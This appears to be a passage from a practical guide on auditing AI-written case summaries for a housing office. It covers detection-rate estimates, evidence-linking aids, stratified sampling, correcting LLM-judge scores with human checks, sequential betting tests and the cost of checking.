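Two people can measure how well they detect real errors by checking the same summaries independently. Suppose the first finds 30 failing summaries, the second finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second checker found 18 of the first checker's 30, which suggests that she finds 60% of failures. If her 24 are 60% of the total, there are 40 failing summaries. Between them, the two checkers found 36 (30 + 24 − 18), so they both missed about four.

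In general, if one checker finds *a* failures and the other finds *b*, with *c* in common, the estimated total is *ab*/*c*. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and seeing how many of the next catch already have marks. The estimate is rough when the numbers are small. Here, the total could plausibly be from 36 to about 45.

The calculation assumes that each checker is equally likely to find a failure whether or not the other found it. In practice, both will find the obvious failures and may miss the same subtle ones. Suppose another 20 summaries fail because the model expanded an abbreviation wrongly but plausibly, and neither checker notices. The lists would still contain 30, 24 and 18 summaries, and the estimate would still be 40, but the true total would be 60. The estimate is therefore best read as a minimum.

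This holds only if the listed failures are real. If each list included three false alarms that the other checker did not share, the correct calculation would be 27 × 21 / 18, or about 32. The checkers need to finish their work without seeing each other's results, then settle their disagreements before anyone calculates the estimate.

A second checker also catches some of what the first one missed. If two checkers each find 60% of failures independently, together they find 84%, though shared blind spots will lower that figure. According to Becker and colleagues, experiments have had mixed results on whether a second searcher reduces the extra misses that occur when targets are rare.

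Reading everything twice is an inefficient way to find out whether a batch contains any failures. At a 5% failure rate, two such checkers would each have to read 70 summaries for a 95% chance of finding a failure, or 140 readings in total, while one checker working alone would need 99. Double checking is more useful for estimating what share of failures checkers catch, which may require a second reading of only a random part of the audit, and for individual summaries where a missed error could do serious harm.

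### When checkers disagree

Two checkers may disagree because one missed an error, or because both saw it and only one thought it mattered. Checkers also differ in their overall ratings of quality. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, 15 surgeons rated AI summaries with moderate consistency, but the 95% interval for their consistency on completeness went as low as 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement.

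Written criteria help with disagreements about importance. Fox and colleagues had pairs of AI models grade how much different facts in a consultation mattered. Without a written guide, the models agreed little more than by chance (kappa 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a guide, kappa was 0.66, although the models and facts differed between the two tests. An outside clinician who used the guide to grade 12 findings, without seeing the existing grades, matched nine exactly and was one grade away on the other three.

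The office should record the reason for each disagreement. If a checker says "I didn't see it", she missed an error, and the office should count the miss when it calculates the detection rate. If she says "I saw it but it doesn't matter", the written standard needs a sentence saying whether that kind of error counts.

### Linking claims to the source

Checkers spend much of their time looking for the right passage in the source, so one way to help them is to link each claim to the passage that supports it. Early tests on summaries were encouraging. In *Traceable Text* (2024), 20 people, mostly patients, answered tricky questions about medical notes and AI summaries that contained real hallucinations. They answered 70% correctly when they could hover over a phrase to see its source, compared with 12.5% when they had only the two texts side by side. They also took 1.8 minutes instead of 2.9,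 but were no more confident.

*GENAUDIT* (Krishna, Ramprasad and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool that links each summary sentence to its evidence, marks words that seem wrong and suggests corrections. Four people checked 96 summaries of news articles, with three minutes for each. They found 62.2% of the wrong words without the tool and 79.4% with it. Ordinary staff might do worse, because the four were the best of 23 candidates and the researchers had added errors to the summaries. The study also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the links and how much from the suggested edits. In a separate test on errors that models had made themselves, about 95% of the words the tool marked were wrong, but it marked only about 40% of the wrong words, so a checker who looked only at the marks would miss most of the errors.

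Later experiments suggest that the kind of help matters a lot. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked AI answers to maths and reading questions. When the model highlighted the facts it had used, the students took about 25% less time, but the share of wrong answers they recognised fell from 72% to 55%. The highlights seem to have made answers look trustworthy whether or not they were right.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) separated evidence from explanation more clearly in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They asked 162 people to check short answers that an AI model had extracted from news articles about wildlife research; 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the whole article, another saw three paragraphs that a search tool had picked out, and a third saw an AI model's explanation of why the answer was or was not correct. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the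 paper's reported accuracy and acceptance rates.

| What people saw | Seconds per answer | Judgements that were right | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 85.7% | about 74% | about 9% |
| Three retrieved paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | about 81% | about 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | about 41% | about 2% |

The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be due to chance, but there was a large difference in how many wrong answers people caught. People who read explanations accepted nearly everything, which was the right decision for the 70% of answers that were correct. In an office where 5% of summaries fail, a checker who passed every one would be 95% accurate but would catch none of the failures.

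The retrieved paragraphs saved more than a quarter of the time without reducing detection, but people also rejected more correct answers, perhaps because three paragraphs did not always contain all the relevant information. For lists and summaries, people with the whole article were the most accurate, but their lead over those with paragraphs could have been due to chance. A checker should therefore be able to open the full source from the linked passage, especially when a claim draws on several parts of the file.

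Links also need to be used to help. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants clicked on sources 63.8% of the time when thinking aloud in front of a researcher, but only 25.8% in an online experiment. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which sources made people more confident in AI answers, and others in which people often did not open the links. Links that people don't open can therefore make them more confident without helping them find errors.

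People use evidence more when it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren (2026) gave people easy access to evidence while they checked factual claims with AI help, and they relied on it consistently. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that 64% of them opened both evidence passages for every claim. They used the evidence less when the AI model also explained its answer. The best design for an office is probably to show the passage beside the claim, without requiring a click or including the model's argument for why the claim is right.

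One study suggests that making users more suspicious of AI-written text is not enough if they lack the time to act on their suspicion. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) gave 26 NASA researchers AI-written drafts to edit. Participants trusted the model less when a display matched each claim to evidence and listed unsupported and omitted claims than when they had ordinary source links (3.7 against 4.2 out of 7). But they left about as much of the draft unchanged, and found the display harder to use. They may still have detected more errors, since editing is a poor measure of detection.

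### Finding what the summary leaves out

Linking each claim in a summary to its source passage works well for catching unsupported claims, because the checker finds either no passage or one about something else. It also works for distortions, because the checker sees the two wordings side by side, such as "severe asthma" and "mild asthma". It can't reveal an omission, because there is no claim to link from. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) note in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that every statement in a summary may be supported even though the summary leaves out a decision or condition that changes the meaning. Correct links on every claim might even make such a summary look complete.

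Knowledgeable readers can notice some omissions without help. Fox and colleagues cite a planted-error study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors. But a doctor knows what a reply to a patient should contain, while a housing officer cannot know that a particular caller mentioned a threat.

A tool that helps checkers find omissions has to start from the source. Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, describe a prototype for lawyers who summarise sworn testimony, using nine transcripts that average about 3,760 lines. A language model lists the key facts in the transcript, with page and line numbers, and the prototype marks each one as present, partly present or missing in the summary. It also checks the summary's citations. In one example, the summary mentions a $10 million life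 insurance policy, but the cited lines support only the amount. Farzi and colleagues did not test the prototype on users, so the paper does not show whether lawyers would find more errors with it.

Fox and colleagues found that language models were close to guessing when asked whether anything was missing from a note summarizing a transcript, but did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the more sensitive of two methods caught only 37% of the notes with omissions. A human checker who relies on a model's list will also miss any facts the model left out.

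A simpler aid would be to use the links between claims and the source to shade every source passage that no claim cites. *Traceable Text* has a version of this, in which readers hold down a key to see which parts of the source the summary covers. Most uncited passages in a long file will have been left out of the summary for good reason, but the checker can skim them for anything important instead of comparing two whole documents from memory.

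The checker could also read the source before she sees the summary and list the facts that matter for the decision. She can then compare her list with the summary, which can't have influenced what she noticed. The argument for this order comes mainly from the experiments in which software marks and misleading summaries changed what people saw or remembered. This method takes at least as long as reading the whole file, so an office with two checkers might ask one to start from the source and the other from the summary. They would probably miss fewer of the same errors, and together they should find more. But the office would have to be careful with the *ab*/*c* estimate. If one checker finds mostly omissions and the other mostly unsupported claims, few failures will be on both lists, and the estimated total will be too high.

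## Choosing which summaries to check and when to stop

Software can flag summaries that may contain errors, often by having a second language model compare each one with its source. Whether checkers should concentrate on the flagged summaries depends on whether the office wants to correct as many failures as possible or to find out how common failures are.

### Two aims, two samples

Suppose a housing office produces 10,000 summaries a year and software flags 1,000 of them. If 40% of the flagged summaries and 2% of the other 9,000 fail, there are 400 + 180 = 580 failures, or 5.8% of the total. The office can afford 300 checks, and we assume for now that its checkers recognise every failure they read.

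| Summaries checked | Failures found, on average | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 at random | 17 | 1.3 points |
| 84 flagged, 216 unflagged | 38 | 1.0 point |
| 200 flagged, 100 unflagged | 82 | 1.3 points |
| 300 flagged | 120 | no estimate |

If the office wants to correct failures, it should use all 300 checks on flagged summaries. It will find about seven times as many failures as a random sample would, but it will learn nothing about the other 9,000 summaries.

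Checking 200 flagged and 100 unflagged summaries finds almost five times as many failures as a random sample, but hardly improves the estimate of the overall rate. The unflagged group makes up 90% of the year's work, and the office has checked only 100 of it. Sampling each group separately is called stratified sampling, and the standard error of the combined estimate is

√(*W*₁²*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *W*₂²*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂),

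where *W* is a group's share of all summaries, *p* its failure rate and *n* the number checked. The second term, for the unflagged group, accounts for over 90% of the variance in the 200/100 design.

The most precise design divides the checks in proportion to each group's size multiplied by its standard deviation, √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the group's failure rate. This gives 1,000 × 0.49 = 490 for the flagged group and 9,000 × 0.14 = 1,260 for the other, so 28% of the checks, or 84, go to flagged summaries. A simple random sample would need about 535 checks to be as precise. The office has to estimate the two failure rates beforehand, but last year's figures or a small pilot are accurate enough, because a slightly wrong split reduces precision only a little.

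### Weighting the results

In the 200/100 design, about 82 of the 300 checked summaries fail. This 27% failure rate is higher than the overall rate because the office deliberately checked mostly flagged summaries. To estimate the overall rate, the office must weight each checked summary by the number of summaries it represents, which is 1,000/200 = 5 for a flagged one and 9,000/100 = 90 for an unflagged one. The estimated total is then 80 × 5 + 2 × 90 = 580 failures, or 5.8% of the 10,000 summaries, which matches the true total.

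The large weights also make this design imprecise. If the checkers find three unflagged failures instead of two, the estimate rises from 5.8% to 6.7%. They have a 13% chance of finding none, which would lower the estimate to about 4%.

Weighting works only if the office knows each summary's chance of selection. If a manager adds 20 summaries to the sample because they "looked odd", nobody can say how many others each one represents. The checkers should read them and correct any errors, but leave them out of the estimate.

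### Failures without a flag

In the example, 180 of the 580 failures are unflagged. Even if the office checked all 1,000 flagged summaries and corrected every error in them, almost a third of the failures would remain. If it never checked the unflagged summaries, it could not tell whether 18 failures remained or 1,800. The office therefore always needs to check some unflagged summaries at random.

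Looking only at flagged summaries can be misleading, as a large medical dataset shows. In *Resp-Agent* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a small language model wrote 238,074 short clinical summaries to accompany recordings of breathing and coughing. Simple rules flagged 3,356 of them as empty, too long or containing leftover instructions. A stronger model reviewed the flagged summaries and rewrote 1,774. It also reviewed a random 2,300 of the unflagged summaries and found problems in 116, or 5%.

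Zhang and colleagues cite a rewrite rate of 0.75% (1,774 rewrites out of 238,074 summaries) as evidence of high quality. But if 5% of the unflagged summaries have a fault, about 11,800 more summaries are faulty, nearly seven times as many as the model rewrote. The weighted estimate of the overall fault rate is then 5.7%. Many of those faults may be trivial, and the 5% is uncertain because the reviewer was a model, not a person.

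### Choosing the groups

An office with no flagging software can group its summaries in other ways, such as by language, length or interviewer, as long as the failure rate differs between groups. Merlo and colleagues compared several ways of grouping a language model's verdicts on whether documents were relevant to a search. Grouping by the verdict itself worked best. The verdict predicted whether the model was wrong better than the model's own confidence did, for all three models and all three collections tested. Grouping by verdict reduced the human checks needed for a 5-point margin by up to 85% compared with simple random sampling.

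A housing office might do the equivalent by separating summaries that mention a risk to someone's safety from those that don't. It could then make sure it checks enough of the second group, where summaries that omitted a threat would be.

Stratifying does not always save so much. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) calculates the savings from assigning more human checks to the group of cases where a model's ratings are a poorer guide to human ratings. This saved up to 12.9% when the difference between groups was very large, and barely 2% when it was moderate. Dividing the checks badly between groups can also increase the number needed. In one of Kim's examples, with two groups of 500, the best division needs 94 human ratings, while another needs 195 for the same precision.

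### Combining model scores with human checks

A model judge is a language model that grades another model's output. It can score all 10,000 summaries cheaply, but its average score is not a reliable estimate of the failure rate, even if it usually agrees with people. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge is right a fraction *r* of the time, its estimate can be off by up to 1 − *r* in either direction. For a judge that is right 95% of the time, that is 5 percentage points, almost as much as the failure rate in the example.

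People can correct the judge's average by checking a random subset of the summaries it scored. The simplest version adds the judge's mean score for all summaries to the mean difference in the subset, calculated as the human verdict minus the judge's score. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. According to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the estimate is right on average for any sample size. Unlike the Rogan-Gladen correction, this method doesn't require measuring the judge's detection and false alarm rates separately.

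An estimate that is right on average can still be imprecise. Suppose the office scores each flagged summary 1 and each unflagged one 0, so the mean score across all summaries is 10%. It checks 300 summaries at random and by chance draws 40 flagged ones instead of the expected 30. Sixteen of those fail, as do five of the 260 unflagged ones, so the human failure rate is 21/300, or 7.0%. The mean score in the sample is 40/300, or 13.3%. The corrected estimate is 10% + (7.0% − 13.3%) = 3.7%, which is further from the true 5.8% than the 7.0% from the human checks alone.

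The method has overcorrected. It treats the ten surplus flags as ten surplus failures, but a flagged summary is only 38 percentage points more likely to fail than an unflagged one. The remedy is to multiply the scores by a weight, λ:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (mean score overall − mean score in the sample).

With λ = 0.38, the estimate is 7.0% − 0.38 × 3.3%, or 5.7%. For random samples of 300, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points with unweighted scores, 1.3 with human checks alone and 1.2 with the best weight.

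The best weight is the covariance between the scores and the human verdicts, divided by the variance of the scores. It leaves a share 1 − ρ² of the variance in the human verdicts unexplained, where ρ is the correlation between the scores and the verdicts. The number of checks needed is proportional to this unexplained variance, so a correlation of 0.7 reduces the number to 1 − 0.7², or 51%, of what it would be without the scores. The flag in the example has a correlation of only 0.49 with failure, so it saves about a quarter of the checks.

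Kim turns this into a planning formula. Let *n*\* be the number of human checks that would be enough without a model, and *N* the number of summaries that the model scores. Rearranged, the formula for the number of human checks needed is

*n* = *N*(1 − ρ²) / (*N*/*n*\* − ρ²).

With 10,000 summaries, a correlation of 0.7 and a target equivalent to 300 human checks, the office needs 156 human checks. Scoring more summaries with the model cannot reduce that number below *n*\*(1 − ρ²), or 153 here. In Kim's example, the squared correlation is 0.7 (a correlation of about 0.84), and 65 human ratings plus 2,000 model ratings are equivalent to 200 human ratings.

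The office has to estimate the correlation from a pilot, and if the pilot makes the judge look better than it is, the office will do too few human checks. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low correlation. The formula also assumes the human verdict is correct. If checkers find only 60% of failures, the combined method will give a precise estimate of the failures they find, not of all failures, and the office still has to correct for those they miss.

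### When a model judge is worth using

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran large simulations to find out how good a judge must be to be useful. When the judge's squared correlation with human judgments was 0.4, each human check was worth about one and a half checks without the judge. Below 0.2, the judge was not worth using. The flag in the housing example is just above that cutoff, at 0.24, and makes 300 human checks worth about 390 without it.

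Arawjo recommends at least 30 human verdicts for each condition being compared. That is too few when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 5.8%, 30 random checks have a 17% chance of containing no failures, which would leave the office unable to tell how well the scores identify failures.

Arawjo also advises making the correction even when the judge agrees well with people. In one simulated case with pass/fail scores, agreement was "almost perfect" by the usual labels (kappa 0.81), yet about 37% of comparisons based on the judge's uncorrected scores found a difference that did not exist. The office should also use different summaries for adjusting the judge's instructions and for the correction, because otherwise the judge will look more accurate on the summaries used for the correction than on the rest.

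Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of human verdicts needed by more than half. In their experiments on exam questions and chatbot answers, larger reductions were rare and occurred only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones. Finding an error in a summary may be easier than avoiding it while writing, so a model might judge summaries better than it writes them, but an office would need its own human checks to find out.

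### When the judge makes the same mistakes

A model judge may misread an abbreviation such as "MS" in the same way as the summariser did, so it can fail to flag some of the most plausible errors.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept the same false claim with probability

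*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose the summariser and the judge each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 1%. With a correlation of 0.25, which Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' written answers, both accept 3.25%. The judge therefore accepts about a third of the false claims that the summariser accepts, compared with a tenth of false claims in general. An office that tested the judge on randomly invented errors would expect it to catch 90% of the summariser's mistakes, but it would catch only about two thirds.

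Choosing a judge from another company gives limited protection against shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on five sets of true and false statements. In one analysis based on the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In a second analysis, that share rose slightly. The accuracy of the individual models mattered more than whether they came from different families. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also reports that errors were correlated across vendors and across two kinds of judge, and that this persisted in each vendor's more expensive models.

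Adding more judges has the same limitation. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.39, so by the design-effect formula for grouped samples, their nine votes were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about two, independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same quality. Some of the gap may be due to the test items, since people also disagreed about many of them. Still, an office should not exempt a summary from random checking just because several models passed it.

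If the office uses the judge's flags to find failures, it never sees those that the judge misses because of shared mistakes. If it uses the judge's scores to estimate the failure rate, random human checks still remove the bias on average, provided that people recognise the errors. However, shared mistakes lower the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings, so the office needs more human checks for the same precision.

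### Checking until the result looks good

An ordinary confidence interval assumes that the office fixed the number of checks in advance, or at least did not base it on the results. In practice, a manager may look at the results after 59 summaries, dislike them and ask for a few more checks.

Suppose 5% of summaries fail, which the office considers unacceptable. Each of the following rules would wrongly accept a large batch at most 5% of the time: no failures in 59 checks, at most one in 93, two in 124, three in 153, or four in 181. That limit holds if the office chooses one rule beforehand. If it starts with the first rule and moves on to the next each time the batch doesn't pass, the risk rises to about 12%. Zhou and colleagues point out that with no limit on how many times the results are tested, an ordinary test is certain to give the wrong answer eventually.

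A checker can safely stop early once the verdict can no longer change, such as when she finds a third failure under a rule that allows two. But she should not report the share of failures so far as the failure rate, because stopping on a failure tends to make that share too high.

Stopping once the interval is narrow enough seems safer, since the office is not waiting for a particular answer. Merlo and colleagues use this rule, but they calculate the margin with the ordinary formula, which gives zero when no errors have appeared. For rare failures, the rule needs a minimum sample size, or checking could stop after ten sound summaries. Even with a minimum, checking would tend to stop early in samples that happened to contain few failures.

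The problem also affects estimates that combine human checks with model scores. *CELEUS* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models efficiently, notes that classical prediction-powered inference mainly provides intervals for a sample size fixed in advance.

### Tests that allow stopping at any time

Anytime-valid tests remain correct no matter how often the office looks at the results or when it stops checking. One way to build them is to treat the audit as a series of bets against the claim the office hopes to disprove.

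Suppose the office wants to disprove that at least 5% of summaries fail, and suspects that the true rate is nearer 1%. It starts with an imaginary £1 and checks summaries chosen at random. Each sound summary multiplies the money by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, and each failed one multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. If exactly 5% of summaries fail, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 1.042 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1, so the bet is fair. If more fail, the office loses money on average.

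Someone who starts with £1 and makes only fair or unfavourable bets, without borrowing, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. The office can therefore look at its total after every summary and stop as soon as the total reaches £20, while keeping its risk of wrongly concluding that the failure rate is below 5% to at most 5%. Statisticians call this kind of running total an e-process.

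The freedom to stop requires some extra checks. With no failures, the total reaches £20 after 73 summaries, while the fixed rule needs 59. With one failure, the numbers are 113 and 93. But an office that finds an early failure can carry on checking, which the fixed rule does not allow.

The same idea produces a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true rate, so the office can stop checking after any of them. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents one for auditing company accounts. An AI system predicts how badly each transaction is misstated. Software then picks the next transaction for a person to check at random, using known probabilities that favour larger sums and larger predicted misstatements. The software updates the interval after each check, and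 the audit ends when the interval is narrow enough.

The method still gives valid intervals if the predictions are poor. If they are unrelated to the real errors, the method gradually stops using them. An office could weight each case by its seriousness instead of by the sum of money. This would estimate the share of the year's work that had gone wrong, with serious cases counting for more.

Most offices receive summaries continuously rather than in one batch. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a method for checking cases as they arrive. Model judges score each case, and software decides at random whether to send it to a person, keeping the long-run share of human checks within a budget. The office can stop the human checks once its estimate is precise enough. The method assumes that the source of the cases doesn't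 change, an assumption that fails when the supplier updates the summarizing model.

### Searching for the weakest group

Sometimes the office wants to know whether the tool is failing badly on any particular kind of case. An auditor who finds two errors in interpreted calls will probably check more of them. That is a sensible way to look for a weakness, but ordinary statistical tests do not account for choosing each check based on earlier results.

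Zhou and colleagues apply the betting approach to this kind of search. Their test uses two bets. The first is against the claim that the system performs acceptably on every group above a minimum size (5% of cases in their experiments). The second is against the claim that the auditor's search method will eventually find a group on which it doesn't. If the first bet succeeds, the auditor has shown that the system has a weak spot. If the second succeeds, the system has passed this audit. The second bet can start only after the auditor has used up a preset search budget because, as they prove, no valid test could do better than guessing before then.

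They tried it on a language model that extracts social circumstances, such as housing stability, substance use and safety concerns, from clinical notes. People had already labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The model's labels matched theirs 88% of the time overall, but the figure ranged from 58% to 100% by category. If the true figure were 88% in every category, chance alone would put the worst of the 28 at about 81%, so 58% is a real weakness that the overall figure doesn't show.

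Zhou and colleagues set the minimum acceptable agreement at 83% and used an automated auditor that had access to the text of each query but not its category. The auditor learned to sample more from the categories with the lowest agreement (the correlation between a category's agreement and how often it was sampled was −0.84). They ran four versions of the test with this auditor. The best version adjusted its bets as it learned and allowed for a period of searching before the auditor found anything.

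How quickly an audit finds a weakness depends mostly on the auditor. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues deliberately made a model worse at chemistry questions. An auditor that knew where the weakness was could prove it with 15 to 25 checks, but auditors that followed a plan fixed in advance often passed the faulty model. A pass therefore means only that this search found nothing, and a pass from a weak auditor is very little evidence that the model is sound. A housing office would do well to start with the groups of summaries that its own staff suspect, such as those of interpreted or very long calls.

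### After a model or prompt changes

A model update can raise the failure rate without changing the number of flags. Suppose that after an update, the software still flags 1,000 of 10,000 summaries and 40% of those still fail, but the failure rate among unflagged summaries rises from 2% to 6%. Total failures rise from 580 (5.8%) to 940 (9.4%). An office that monitors only the flagged summaries will miss this increase, and if it keeps applying last year's failure rates to the numbers of flagged and unflagged summaries, it will still report 5.8%.

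The same applies to any correction for a judge's errors. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well a judge told right answers from wrong ones by subtracting its false alarm rate from its detection rate. A perfect judge scores 1 and one that guesses scores 0. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on another's. In one comparison, applying the same correction to both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was better.

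Judges may be particularly unreliable at noticing that a new version is worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because they accept wrong answers they would have given too. It recommends measuring the judge's errors separately for each pair of judge and model. An office therefore needs new human checks after an update to the summariser or the judge.

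Those checks should include plenty of unflagged summaries. If the office had checked 216 of them before the update and checks another 216 afterwards, it would expect about 4 failures in the first set and 13 in the second. The estimated rise of 4 percentage points would have a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the office would have only a slightly better than even chance of detecting the change.

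A running bet suits this task because the office can start it on the day of the update and look at it every week. To test whether the unflagged failure rate is still 2% or lower, the office multiplies its stake by 3 (0.06/0.02) for each failure and by 0.96 (0.94/0.98) for each sound summary, and raises the alarm when the stake reaches £20. If the true rate has risen to 6%, the alarm comes after about 110 to 155 checks on average. At 20 checks a week, that is six to eight weeks, during which people are acting on the faulty summaries. Checking 100 in the first week and fewer later would raise the alarm sooner at almost no extra cost.

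The office may not know when a change happened. Suppliers sometimes alter a model without telling their customers, and the callers or the subjects they raise can change too. A bet that has run for a year while the tool was good will have lost nearly all its money by the time the tool gets worse, and may take a long time to recover. The office can fix this by regularly placing a new small bet and adding up the winnings, so that one bet always starts close to the change. Zhou and colleagues use the same technique to allow for their auditor's learning period.

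The share of flagged summaries is also worth watching, because the software computes it for every summary at no cost. If it rises from 10% to 15% in a week with 1,000 summaries, something has almost certainly changed, though it could be the callers, the summariser or the flagging software. A steady share is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because errors the software cannot recognise do not affect it.

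## What checking costs and when it pays

Suppose an office produces 10,000 summaries a year and each one saves staff 20 minutes, or about 3,333 hours in total. Fully comparing a summary with its source takes 40 minutes. Checking them all would take about 6,667 hours, twice the time saved and roughly a year's work for four people. Checking a random 300 would take 200 hours, or 6% of the time saved. But if 5% of summaries fail, about 485 of the 500 failures will be among the 9,700 that nobody checks.

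### What the office pays for

The checker spends most of the 40 minutes reading the source. In an audit, she must also record her verdict, the error and the passage that proves it, which a user correcting her own copy can skip. Organising a sample adds to the cost of each check. In an example from *Tables for Determining Expected Cost Per Unit under MIL-STD-105D Single Sampling Schemes* (Brown and Rutemiller, 1974), inspecting an item costs $1.80 in a random sample but $1.20 when inspectors check the whole batch.

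Second opinions take fairly little time if the office limits them. Having a colleague reread 30 of the 300 summaries adds 20 hours. Correcting a summary may take a minute, or much longer if someone has to ring the caller again. Checking can also delay cases, since a summary that waits a week for a checker holds up the case. Any remaining errors mostly harm the people the summaries describe, and the office's budget never includes that harm.

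### How long checking takes

Several published times are for drafts that a clinician edits before sending or filing, not for summaries that someone compares with a long source. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that AI-drafted replies to patients save about 20 seconds per message, and warns that the mental effort of reviewing drafts may offset the saving. Over 10,000 messages, the saving comes to 56 hours. Auditing 300 messages at five minutes each would take 25 of those hours, so a sample that takes 6% of the time saved in one office can take almost half of it in another.

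*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI scribes, cites a simulation in which editing each draft consultation note took a mean of 4.5 minutes. It adds that studies seldom measure the work of editing.

In the largest study of AI drafts, researchers analysed 146,000 online portal conversations between patients and their doctors. They warned in 2026 that doctors may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*. The researchers measured how much of the text needed editing, but left measuring the time it takes to future work. One of them, the family doctor Tim Burdick, said that colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages, and guessed that doctors would have to edit less than 30% of a draft to benefit substantially.

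Comparing a summary with a long source is slower. In Chung and colleagues' study, clinicians took about 2.4 minutes to judge each claim against hospital records. At that pace, a checker could judge about 17 claims in 40 minutes, without looking for omissions. The invented office's 40 minutes is therefore not excessive, and it may be too short for a long file.

### When checking one summary pays

If staff time costs £30 an hour, a 40-minute check costs £20. Suppose that a failing summary does £150 of harm on average if nobody corrects it. A check prevents that harm only if the summary fails and the checker notices. With a failure rate *p*, a detection rate *s* and harm *h*, the expected benefit of a check is *psh*, so a check that costs *c* pays if

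*c* < *psh*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/(*sh*).

If checkers find every failing summary, the threshold is 20/150, or about 13%. If they find only 60% of them, it rises to 20/(0.6 × 150), or about 22%, because the office pays for the same reading but prevents less harm.

Corrections and false alarms raise the threshold slightly. If correcting a failure costs *r*, a check that catches one gains only *h* − *r*. If checkers wrongly fail a share *f* of sound summaries and settling each false alarm costs *w*, the average check costs an extra (1 − *p*)*fw*. With a 2% false alarm rate and a cost of £10 per correction or false alarm, the threshold rises from 22% to 24%.

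Making checks quicker has a larger effect. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, showing people retrieved paragraphs instead of the whole article cut checking time by 28% with no loss of detection. The same saving here would reduce the cost of a check to about £14.40 and the threshold from 22% to 16%. A 4.5-minute edit costs £2.25. If it caught 60% of failures, it would pay for itself at any failure rate above 2.5%. That is a good reason to have people who were present read the draft while they still remember the conversation.

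### When the tool itself does not pay

An office whose failure rate is above 13% can go back to writing summaries by hand instead of checking everything. The table shows the average value of each AI summary compared with a handwritten one, assuming for now that handwritten summaries never fail. Each AI summary saves 20 minutes, worth £10. The short check takes ten minutes, covers only the claims that matter most, and finds 60% of failures.

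| Failure rate | No check | Short check | Full check that finds every failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | £7.00 | £3.80 | −£10.00 |
| 5% | £2.50 | £2.00 | −£10.00 |
| 7% | −£0.50 | £0.80 | −£10.00 |
| 10% | −£5.00 | −£1.00 | −£10.00 |
| 15% | −£12.50 | −£4.00 | −£10.00 |

A failure rate of 15% is above the 13% threshold, so a full check is better than no check. But it still loses £10 per summary, because it takes 20 minutes longer than the summary saves. In this office, the best choice is to leave summaries unchecked when the failure rate is below about 5.6%, use the short check between 5.6% and 8.3%, and write summaries by hand above 8.3%.

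If 3% of handwritten summaries also fail and do the same harm, each handwritten summary costs £4.50 on average, and the tool with a short check is worth using as long as no more than about 16% of its summaries fail. An office can't tell which of these limits applies until it has measured how often its handwritten summaries fail.

### Rare errors that do great harm

The average harm from a failing summary can be £150 even if most do much less and a few do far more. Suppose 99 failing summaries in 100 each do £50 of harm, mostly in wasted time, and the other does £10,000 because a family loses its home or an officer overlooks a violent former partner. The average is then about £150.

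The office is unlikely to learn the true average harm from its sample. If it finds 15 failing summaries, there is an 86% chance that none of them is the grave kind. It would then estimate the average harm at £50, a third of the true figure.

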